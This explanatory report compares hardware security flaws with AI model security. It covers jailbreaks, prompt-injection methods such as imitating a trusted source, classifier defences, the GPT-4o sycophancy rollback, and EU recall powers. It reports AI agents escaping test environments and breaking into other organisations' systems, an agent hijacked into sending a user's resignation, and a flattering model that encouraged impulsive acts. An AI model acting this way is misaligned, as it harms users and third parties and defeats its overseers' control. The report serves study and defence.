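The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes how quickly these attacks have improved. Battering RAM, from autumn 2025, could change the data the processor received but worked only with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, from the same autumn, worked on DDR5 but could only observe data, and had to slow the memory down. DDRop changes data on DDR5 at full speed.

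### Is physical access out of scope?

AMD and Intel had already decided before DDRop not to defend against this kind of attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and refers to earlier statements about attacks on DDR4.

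There is a reasonable engineering case for leaving out freshness checks. Intel's original SGX, an older technology for protecting part of a program, checked freshness only for a small area of memory, at first 128 megabytes. It used a tree of counters that the processor had to consult and update as the data changed. A cloud server may have thousands of times as much memory, and the checks would take up space and slow it down. Without them, the protection is still useful against someone who breaks into the provider's software remotely but cannot enter the building.

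But the chip makers recommend the technology for servers in remote places, where a stranger might well reach the machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, published in October 2025. They also do little to draw attention to their exclusion of physical attacks. The article identifies more than a dozen other organisations whose public assurances about these products were confusing, misleading or false. Moore, a security veteran quoted in the article, was surprised that the makers exclude physical access when "it's the entire point".

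AMD has sometimes defended against attacks that its threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access, for which the company released mitigations in December 2025. That attack targeted AMD's security processor, which new firmware could protect, whereas adding freshness to all of a server's memory would probably take new hardware. What a manufacturer defends against may therefore depend as much on cost as on who the attackers are.

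Customers can reduce the risk by asking who can enter the building and how the provider checks memory modules before installing them. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get an interposer into a server: through a technician or other insider, by tampering with equipment before it arrives, or through a government order. Guards and cameras help against insiders, but the provider hires the guards, so a customer who adopted confidential computing because it did not trust the provider still has to trust it.

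### Who holds the device

The same hardware flaw can be a minor risk for one purpose and a complete failure for another. Apple uses the secure boot chain both to protect owners from thieves and to stop owners from running software it has not approved. For the second purpose, the attacker is the owner, who has the phone all day and knows the passcode.

| What the protection is for | Who has the device | Does the need for physical access help? |
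|---|---|---|
| Keeping an iPhone owner's data from remote criminals | The owner | Yes |
| Keeping the data on a seized iPhone from the police | The police | No, so the passcode and Secure Enclave must hold |
| Keeping an owner from running unapproved software | The owner | No |
| Keeping a cloud customer's data from outside hackers | The cloud provider | Yes |
| Keeping a cloud customer's data from the provider | The cloud provider | No |

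A manufacturer that calls a permanent flaw acceptable because exploiting it requires physical access is claiming that likely attackers will not have that access. Apple could claim this about checkm8 for most of its customers, but not all. Chip makers cannot claim it about DDRop to a customer who wants protection from the cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to the hardware. An AI developer cannot claim it about a downloadable model, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can get a copy.

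## Jailbreaks and prompt injection: protecting a model from outside its weights

People who attack a hosted AI model can only send it text, but that is often enough for an attack to succeed. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in a web page, email or document for someone's AI assistant to read. No developer has managed to remove either weakness from the weights, so providers rely heavily on protections outside them, much as the computer industry did with Spectre.

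### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The sequence can include the provider's system prompt, the user's question, a web page the model has just fetched and the model's own working notes. Markers called role tags show where each part came from. Developers train models to give the parts different authority, so that a model follows the system prompt when it conflicts with the user's request, and uses a web page as a source of facts but not of instructions.

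Nothing in the network enforces this ranking. A processor has a circuit that checks whether a program may read an address, and Meltdown worked because the check took effect too late. A language model has no such circuit, and it processes role tags as tokens, in the same calculation as the text they label. Training makes the model more likely to ignore an instruction in a web page but does not guarantee that it will.

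A developer trains the model on many dangerous requests until refusing becomes its most likely response to them. An unusually worded request can differ so much from those examples that the model becomes more likely to answer than to refuse, and there are far too many possible wordings to test them all.

### The role confusion experiments

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well models keep track of role tags. To measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, they wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags in turn and recorded the network's internal values. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the tag from those values. Because the words were the same in every version, the probe could learn only the effect of the tag.

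The researchers first used the probe on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, it rated the model's working notes as 85 per cent likely to be the model's own reasoning. When they removed every tag, the figure was 83 per cent. When they tagged the whole conversation as coming from the user, it was 85 per cent, with only a 2 per cent probability of "user". The style of the notes had the same effect inside the network as the tag, and outweighed it when the two conflicted.

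The result held for 200 real conversations and four models. The researchers took text written by users and tagged it as tool output, the form in which a prompt injection reaches an AI agent (a model that can take actions). The probe still gave it a 76 to 88 per cent probability of coming from the user.

If models judge a text's source by its style, an attacker should gain authority by imitating a trusted source. Ye and colleagues tested this on six OpenAI models that had done very well on standard safety tests:

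| Test | Success of ordinary attacks | Success with imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 313 harmful requests to o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models | 0–4% | Over 80% |
| The same requests to three GPT-5 models | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| 100 attempts to make an agent leak a secret file | 0–2%, but 26% on one model | 56–70% |

When another model rephrased the attack texts, keeping the argument but removing the imitation, the success rate fell from 61 per cent to 10 per cent. In a further 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the probe's reading predicted the outcome before the agent had produced a word. Attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time when they caused the least confusion and 70 per cent when they caused the most.

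Changing only the style changed the result so much that this is good evidence that confusion about the source causes these attacks. It is less certain how far this finding applies to the newest models. A probe needs access to a model's internal values, so the researchers could use it only on open-weight models. The models they probed had 20 to 120 billion weights, and the models they attacked date from 2025.

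In a July 2026 MIT Technology Review article, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, Ye and Cui say they have since seen similar results on models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Ye sees "a real probability" that the problem is unsolvable. The article's opening goes further and calls full security impossible, whereas the paper treats reliable separation of roles as an open research question. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, admires the paper but tells the magazine that leading models are "much harder to prompt-inject now". He doubts this is enough for highly sensitive uses.

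Developers have mostly responded to prompt injection by training models on known attacks. Ye and colleagues object that this teaches a model to recognise particular attacks, so each new one needs more training. The training can also make the model less useful. A model trained to treat every request to upload a file as a possible attack will also be less likely to comply when the request comes from its user.

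### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. David C, its technical director for platforms research, gave the warning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

SQL injection is an old attack on websites that use a database. A vulnerable website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then never treats the text as a command, which protects against the whole class of attack.

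Prompt injection and SQL injection both make a system treat data as instructions, but David C argues that programmers can enforce a real distinction between the two in a database and not in a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, can make attacks harder, but the model may still follow instructions in that text. Developers who expect an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query may therefore buy a product that claims to stop prompt injection and then give their assistant too much power.

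David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can usually correct such a program. With a language model, he says, they should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve:

- Ordinary software, rather than the model, should decide which actions are allowed.
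- While a model processes text from some outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant that reads email from strangers should not have tools that a stranger couldn't be trusted with.
- Operators should log what the model does with its tools, because attackers usually need practice and their failed attempts may show up first.
- If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it should not use a language model for the job.

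His warning draws on the history of SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, when most websites used databases and few developers had protected them. Safe methods such as parameterised queries became the default only after about a decade of break-ins. He fears that AI will go through a similar period, but without an equivalent fix to end it.

The argument concerns current models and does not rule out a network with a real boundary, so the headline of CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* is a little too strong. But the companies that sell these models largely agree with the argument. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. In OpenAI's demonstration,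 a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. These admissions give customers a reason not to buy the agents that both companies are trying to sell, although a company may also find it convenient to describe its product's weakness as unavoidable.

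### Classifiers

A classifier can block a dangerous request or answer even when the model's training fails. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) began with a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They had a model generate thousands of example questions and answers from the list, added variations such as translations and known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the result. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway through.

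Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype protected by classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which was tested on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained a more practical version and tested it automatically. Without classifiers, 86 per cent of the jailbreak attempts got past the model's refusals, and with them, fewer than 5 per cent did. This version added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and caused it to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of real users' requests. The human attackers had tested the prototype, so their results can't be combined with these figures.

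Further testing exposed a weakness in this design. One classifier saw only the question and the other only the answer, so attackers could make both texts look harmless when read separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but needed 50% more computation.

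They then cut the cost with a probe, similar to the one in the role confusion experiments. While the model writes an answer, the probe takes the internal values a that the model has already computed at each token and turns them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Training sets the weights w and the number b, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The system averages the score over neighbouring tokens so a single odd word doesn't stop an answer. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The full classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, which made up about 5.5 per cent of traffic.

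The researchers paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation (previous system = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious flaws found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
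| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The new system uses much less computation than the previous one. If the previous system added about as much as the one from 2025, the new one adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The fall in refusals is less clear. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but by its own measurements the previous system's rate was only 0.073 per cent. The evidence on security is also weaker than the ranking suggests. At the previous system's rate, attackers would have found about four serious flaws in 198,000 attempts. They found one, which is encouraging but could partly be luck.

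The overhead of Meltdown's mitigations also fell, but mainly because Intel removed the flaw from new chips. Classifiers now add less overhead because engineers found a more efficient way to check, but without them the model is still as easy to jailbreak as before.

### The price of a wide safety margin

Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents for good reasons, so a classifier for weapons questions rarely gets in the way of legitimate users. Computer security is harder because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups, from prohibited uses such as writing ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing a known bug. It sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still gains little. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier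 model.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones, but still trained a new classifier to block the technique. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

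According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), many users believed that Anthropic had made Fable 5 less capable, until an outside test showed that the classifier was sending the hardest tasks to the older model. For the next version, Anthropic itself published how much the safeguards reduced performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and lost those points on tasks that had nothing to do with attacking computers.

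As with Spectre, how much users lose depends on their work. Someone who asks Fable about history should lose almost nothing, but someone who debugs network software may lose a good deal. paddo also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack on the protected product ran on the fallback model. The classifiers still limited the damage in those cases, because the fallback model is weaker.

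### Limits on attempts and access

An attacker who fails once can try again. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases. With the safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent.

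Limiting the number of attempts should therefore help, as an iPhone's growing delays after wrong passcodes do. A provider can slow or close an account that keeps triggering its classifiers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users flagged as high-risk. These limits are weaker than Apple's, because a banned user can open another account, while a thief has only one copy of the phone. They also do little against prompt injection, because the attacker needs no account and gets another attempt whenever someone sends an agent to the attacker's web page.

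Providers can also decide who gets the most capable version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on computer security and biology. Organisations that do legitimate work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This spares some professionals false alarms, but Anthropic has to trust its vetting.

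### Fewer tools, and decisions made elsewhere

Restricting what the model can do may help more than trying to recognise attacks. In tests that VentureBeat describes, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed when Opus 4.6 worked in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. With a graphical interface, more than half of persistent attacks succeeded despite the safeguards.

OpenAI gives Atlas users similar advice. It suggests running the agent while logged out of their accounts, so that a hijacked agent has little to steal, and giving it a narrow task rather than telling it to read their email and do whatever is needed. The agent also asks for confirmation before actions such as buying something or sending an email. This protects people who read the request carefully, but people tend to stop doing so over time, as they do with cookie notices.

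A more thorough approach is to keep untrusted text away from the decision about what to do. David C recommends a 2025 design of this kind by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It divides the work:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out, such as "find the latest email from Bob, take the address in it, and send the report there".
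2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and checks this against fixed rules before any action, for instance whether the report may go to an address that came from an email.

An instruction hidden in the email never reaches the model that chose the steps. It can corrupt the address, which is why the rules in the last step matter, but it can't add a step that deletes the user's files. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent. It is also less convenient, because an agent built this way can't do whatever an email asks, even when the user wants it to.

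### Which defences cover the whole class

The test that separated retpolines from site isolation also works here, with an attacker who can choose every word that the model produces.

| Defence | What the attacker can still do | Does it cover the whole class? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse or to ignore injected orders | Anything the model is able to do | No |
| Classifier on the answer | Obtain any answer the classifier doesn't recognise as harmful | No |
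| Account limits | Try again from another account | No |
| Confirmation by the user | Ask for approval and hope the user doesn't read it | For actions that need approval, if the user reads carefully |
| Withholding a tool or a set of data | Nothing with that tool or data | Yes, for what the provider withholds |
| Keeping untrusted text away from decisions | Give false answers about the text | Yes, for the choice of steps |

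All the defences that pass limit actions. They work well against prompt injection, where the harm usually comes from something the agent does, such as sending money or leaking a file. They do nothing against a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon, because the text itself is harmful. Unless a provider changes what the weights contain, it can only try to recognise dangerous answers or keep dangerous people out. These jailbreaks are the harder problem, and the advice to build systems that don't depend on a secure model helps least with them.

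Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in computer security with four criteria: how many kinds of attack a jailbreak makes possible (its breadth), how much it adds to tools that attackers already have, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Breadth measures how much harm one jailbreak allows, so it does not make the distinction above. A company can block a very broad jailbreak and still have blocked only one variant, leaving the same weakness open to the next.

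### What happened when attackers adapted

Results so far mostly match the table. In 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most had reported that almost no attacks got through. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The designers had generally tested against a fixed list of old attacks, which gives little evidence of how well a defence resists an attacker who can study it.

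The best commercial systems have also failed under determined testing. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside their reward programme found universal jailbreaks for one of their intermediate systems, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

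AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its release. According to the security company Penligent, which summarises OpenAI's safety report, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the ones it knew about, and AISI expected to find similar ones if it kept looking, much as researchers kept finding new variants of Spectre after the first ones were mitigated.

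### The rising effort of an attack

Several measurements support Tramèr's point that leading models have become harder to attack. UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, reports that AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak and by late 2025 needed several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that prompt injections were succeeding less often over time. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for computer attacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

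Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the attacker's task. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent under another. Someone with no training in chemistry would not know which answers were wrong. The researchers warn that the difference between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

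These gains are concentrated in the areas where companies have worked hardest. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Jailbreaking a chatbot by typing a prompt is still easy on most subjects, but no longer on the few that worry developers most.

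Having to spend five hours finding a jailbreak may deter a curious teenager, but it is unlikely to stop a government or a criminal group. Once one person finds a jailbreak, others can copy the text, whereas someone using checkm8 needs physical access to each phone. A provider can block a known jailbreak within days, but it can't take back the answers the model gave in the meantime.

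## Withdrawing a model: GPT-4o and downloadable weights

When outside protections do not make a hosted model safe enough, its provider can stop serving it. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, for all users in about a day, whereas Intel had to exchange its flawed Pentiums one chip at a time. Retiring GPT-4o altogether has taken OpenAI more than a year because many people did not want to lose it. A developer cannot withdraw a model at all once it has published the weights for download.

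### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI often retrains the models in ChatGPT without renaming them. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Part of this retraining is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, roughly like this:

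R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is one signal and each w is its weight. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

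The updated model did more than pay compliments. OpenAI found that it also encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of it supporting delusions. OpenAI reacted within days:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April.** After two days of watching early use and user feedback, the company decided that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm.
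- **Monday 28 April.** It began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.
- **Tuesday 29 April.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would have it later that day, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports.

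The new system prompt was a mitigation, while the rollback was a replacement, because OpenAI went back to the old weights without fixing the new ones. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the update, so the old version may well have had a milder form of the same flaw.

OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. The update did well on automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the user trial over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

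The trial was a poor way to catch this flaw because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had made the model flatter users too much. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when the metrics are good.

### Seventeen months to retire GPT-4o

The rollback was easy because every ChatGPT conversation ran on servers OpenAI controlled, and the company still had the earlier weights. Users had nothing to install or send back. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which is about 250 times the estimated number of Pentiums sold. Hardly anyone had a reason to object, since users got back a model they had been using a few days before.

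Retirement was different because it took away a model that some people preferred. OpenAI has retired the model in stages, some of them through the API, which other companies' programs use to reach a model.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o disappears from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrives, then returns for paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | End of GPT-4o in ChatGPT for most users |
| 16 February 2026 | End of the API version tuned for chat |
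| 3 April 2026 | End of GPT-4o in business customers' custom assistants |
| 23 October 2026 | End of the first API version, from May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned end of GPT-4o in the API |

Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed its first withdrawal of GPT-4o within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. In a January 2026 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that these users had wanted more time to move their work to another model and had liked GPT-4o's warmth. It added that newer models had more personality, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

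That percentage probably understates how many people cared. It appears to count all users, although only paying users had regained access to GPT-4o. Even 0.1 per cent of 500 million is half a million people. Some users still want the model back. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes supporters of the Keep4o campaign filling Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints that the newer models had become stupider.

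Users who miss GPT-4o may partly miss something close to what OpenAI was trying to remove. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style that some users had grown attached to. A corrected Pentium differed from the old one only in that it no longer got some divisions wrong. Switching to a new model changes all the answers at once, and a user who took the flattery for warmth will experience the correction as a loss.

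Businesses also depended on GPT-4o, because they had built products on it. OpenAI gave about three months' notice before ending the chat version in the API, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* (2025). Some customers may not know they are affected. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that a plug-in on their site may run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI plans to shut down the same day as GPT-4o.

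OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off overnight at any point in those 17 months. It moved slowly because people relied heavily on the model and OpenAI had no urgent reason to cut them off. If GPT-4o had had a dangerous flaw, OpenAI would have had to choose between keeping a dangerous model in service and breaking its customers' products without warning.

### Copies that nobody can call back

Some Keep4o supporters want to stop depending on OpenAI's decisions. On 7 October 2026 one of them, who posts as BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of GPT-4o as an archive, now that it no longer develops the model. According to 量子位, the proposal does not ask for the training data or OpenAI's methods, and BlueBeba compares this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. OpenAI would not have to pay to keep the model running.

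Because publishing GPT-4o's weights could not be undone, it would give the model's supporters what they want but would also worry a security engineer. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, regretted it and brought the model back within a day. If it published the weights and regretted that, it could not delete the copies other people had downloaded.

OpenAI would also lose control of the system prompt, which it used in April 2025 to reduce the harm. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can write their own prompt, leave out the classifiers and train the model further until it stops refusing. Sinha and colleagues write that the developer of an open model has to defend against attackers with "full white-box access", who can inspect and change every part of the model.

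OpenAI would also be unable to see how people were using downloaded copies. It noticed GPT-4o's flattery partly by monitoring early use, and it could count the model's remaining users because they all reached it through OpenAI's servers. A download counter records how many times people have downloaded a file, but not how many copies are running or what they are used for.

The imitation attack that Ye and colleagues tested worked on both o4-mini, a hosted model, and the gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had released for download in August 2025. OpenAI removed o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026 along with GPT-4o, citing low use. It would have been able to remove o4-mini in response to the attack too, but it has no way to remove the gpt-oss models from other people's computers.

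A developer still has a few options when someone finds a flaw in a model with downloadable weights. It can train and publish a better version, or warn users and recommend a classifier. Changing the licence is less useful. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence whose permissions are irrevocable, so new terms could cover only new versions. A stricter licence might have let OpenAI sue a company that ignored a withdrawal, but it would do little to deter criminals.

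Which users move to a corrected version matters more than how many do. A company whose assistant reads customers' emails is at risk from prompt injection, so it has good reason to switch, although it must first test the new version and repeat any training of its own. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get help with a weapon has no such reason, because the flaw is useful to them. If 99 per cent of users switched, prompt injection would do much less damage, but anyone who wanted to jailbreak the old model could still get a copy.

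This resembles the boot flaws in iPhones, where the risk depended largely on whether the person holding the phone was its owner or an attacker. GPT-4o's flattery is a mixed case because it mainly harms the model's users, but some of them want to keep the model, and they are the most likely to download an archived copy.

### The EU's power to order a withdrawal

The European Union can require a company to withdraw a model. Under *Article 93* of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can demand mitigations only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a risk across the EU, but the article requires only that a withdrawal or recall be "necessary and appropriate".

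In practice the Commission treats recall as a last resort. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal talks with providers as its preferred first step. If those fail, it can demand information, test the model itself and ask for changes. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding before closing the case. Measures under Article 93 are worded as requests, but a company that refuses one risks a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives the maximum as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. He also warns that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that does this work, has too few staff.

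These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. When asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

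The Commission has not ordered one in this case. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

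What an order could achieve depends on the kind of model. The Act defines withdrawal as keeping a product from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. It wrote those definitions for AI systems, but they carry over to models fairly naturally:

| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | The provider limits who in the EU can use it, or for what | The provider limits new downloads from its own site |
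| Withdraw | The provider stops offering it in the EU | The provider takes down its files, while other people's copies stay online |
| Recall | The provider switches it off for existing EU customers | The provider asks users to delete their copies and cannot check whether they do |

The order would work for a hosted model, at least inside the EU. It would matter mainly when a provider was unwilling to act, since OpenAI undid its April update in less time than the Commission needs to exchange letters. A provider could also comply without fixing the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. If the next model has the same weakness, as later models have tended to with jailbreaks, withdrawing the first does not remove the flaw. Pandit would rather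 see regulators specify mitigations, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its provider has dealt with the safety problem.

The Commission can wait until a hosted model goes on sale and still order its withdrawal, but it has to act before an open-weight model's release to prevent copies, because the first ones may be out of reach within minutes. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks from the start of the main training run, which would include the months before anyone can download the weights. But legal experts disagree about how far the Commission's powers apply to a model that is not yet on the market. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale.

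## Taalas HC1: a language model built into a chip

The HC1, a chip that the Toronto company Taalas introduced in February 2026, has the weights of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B built into its wiring and cannot run any other model. The owner of a downloaded model can replace the file with a newer one, but a flaw in the HC1's weights is as permanent as the mistake in an iPhone's boot ROM.

### Weights as wiring

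A model like Llama uses nearly all of its weights to write each token. Most AI chips keep the weights in separate memory and fetch them for every token. If each of Llama 3.1 8B's 8 billion weights took up one byte, the memory would have to deliver 136 terabytes a second for the chip to write 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The memory in Microsoft's Maia 200, a recent AI chip, delivers 7 terabytes a second, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

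The HC1 avoids this by doing the calculation where the weights are. It stores them in mask ROM, read-only memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the chip's wiring. Ljubisa Bajic, who runs Taalas, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor both stores a weight and multiplies by it. He calls this "just a clever trick" and will not explain it. The chip has 53 billion transistors and is close to the largest that a factory can make in one piece.

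Taalas measured the speed of 17,000 tokens a second itself, and Bajic reports it in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. Nvidia's H200 generates about 230 tokens a second for one user of the same model, and the fastest rival, made by Cerebras, about 1,900. Using a public chatbot that ran on the HC1, heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second. CNX Software, a hardware news site, reports similar speeds for typical questions. Its reviewer asked for a 100-page book about the meaning of life and got a 14-chapter outline in 0.064 seconds.

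The HC1's answers are somewhat worse than Llama's usual ones. Taalas rounded the weights to a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which can take only 8 or 64 different values, and Bajic acknowledges that this lowers quality. The company's next design, HC2, uses a standard 4-bit format. Rounding also makes the chip's model slightly different from the one Meta tested, so the HC1 may answer a request that the original refuses.

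To make a chip for a different model, Taalas changes only two of the roughly 100 metal layers. It says it can produce working cards two months after receiving the model's weights. This is very fast for a new chip, but OpenAI needed only about a day to restore the old version of GPT-4o.

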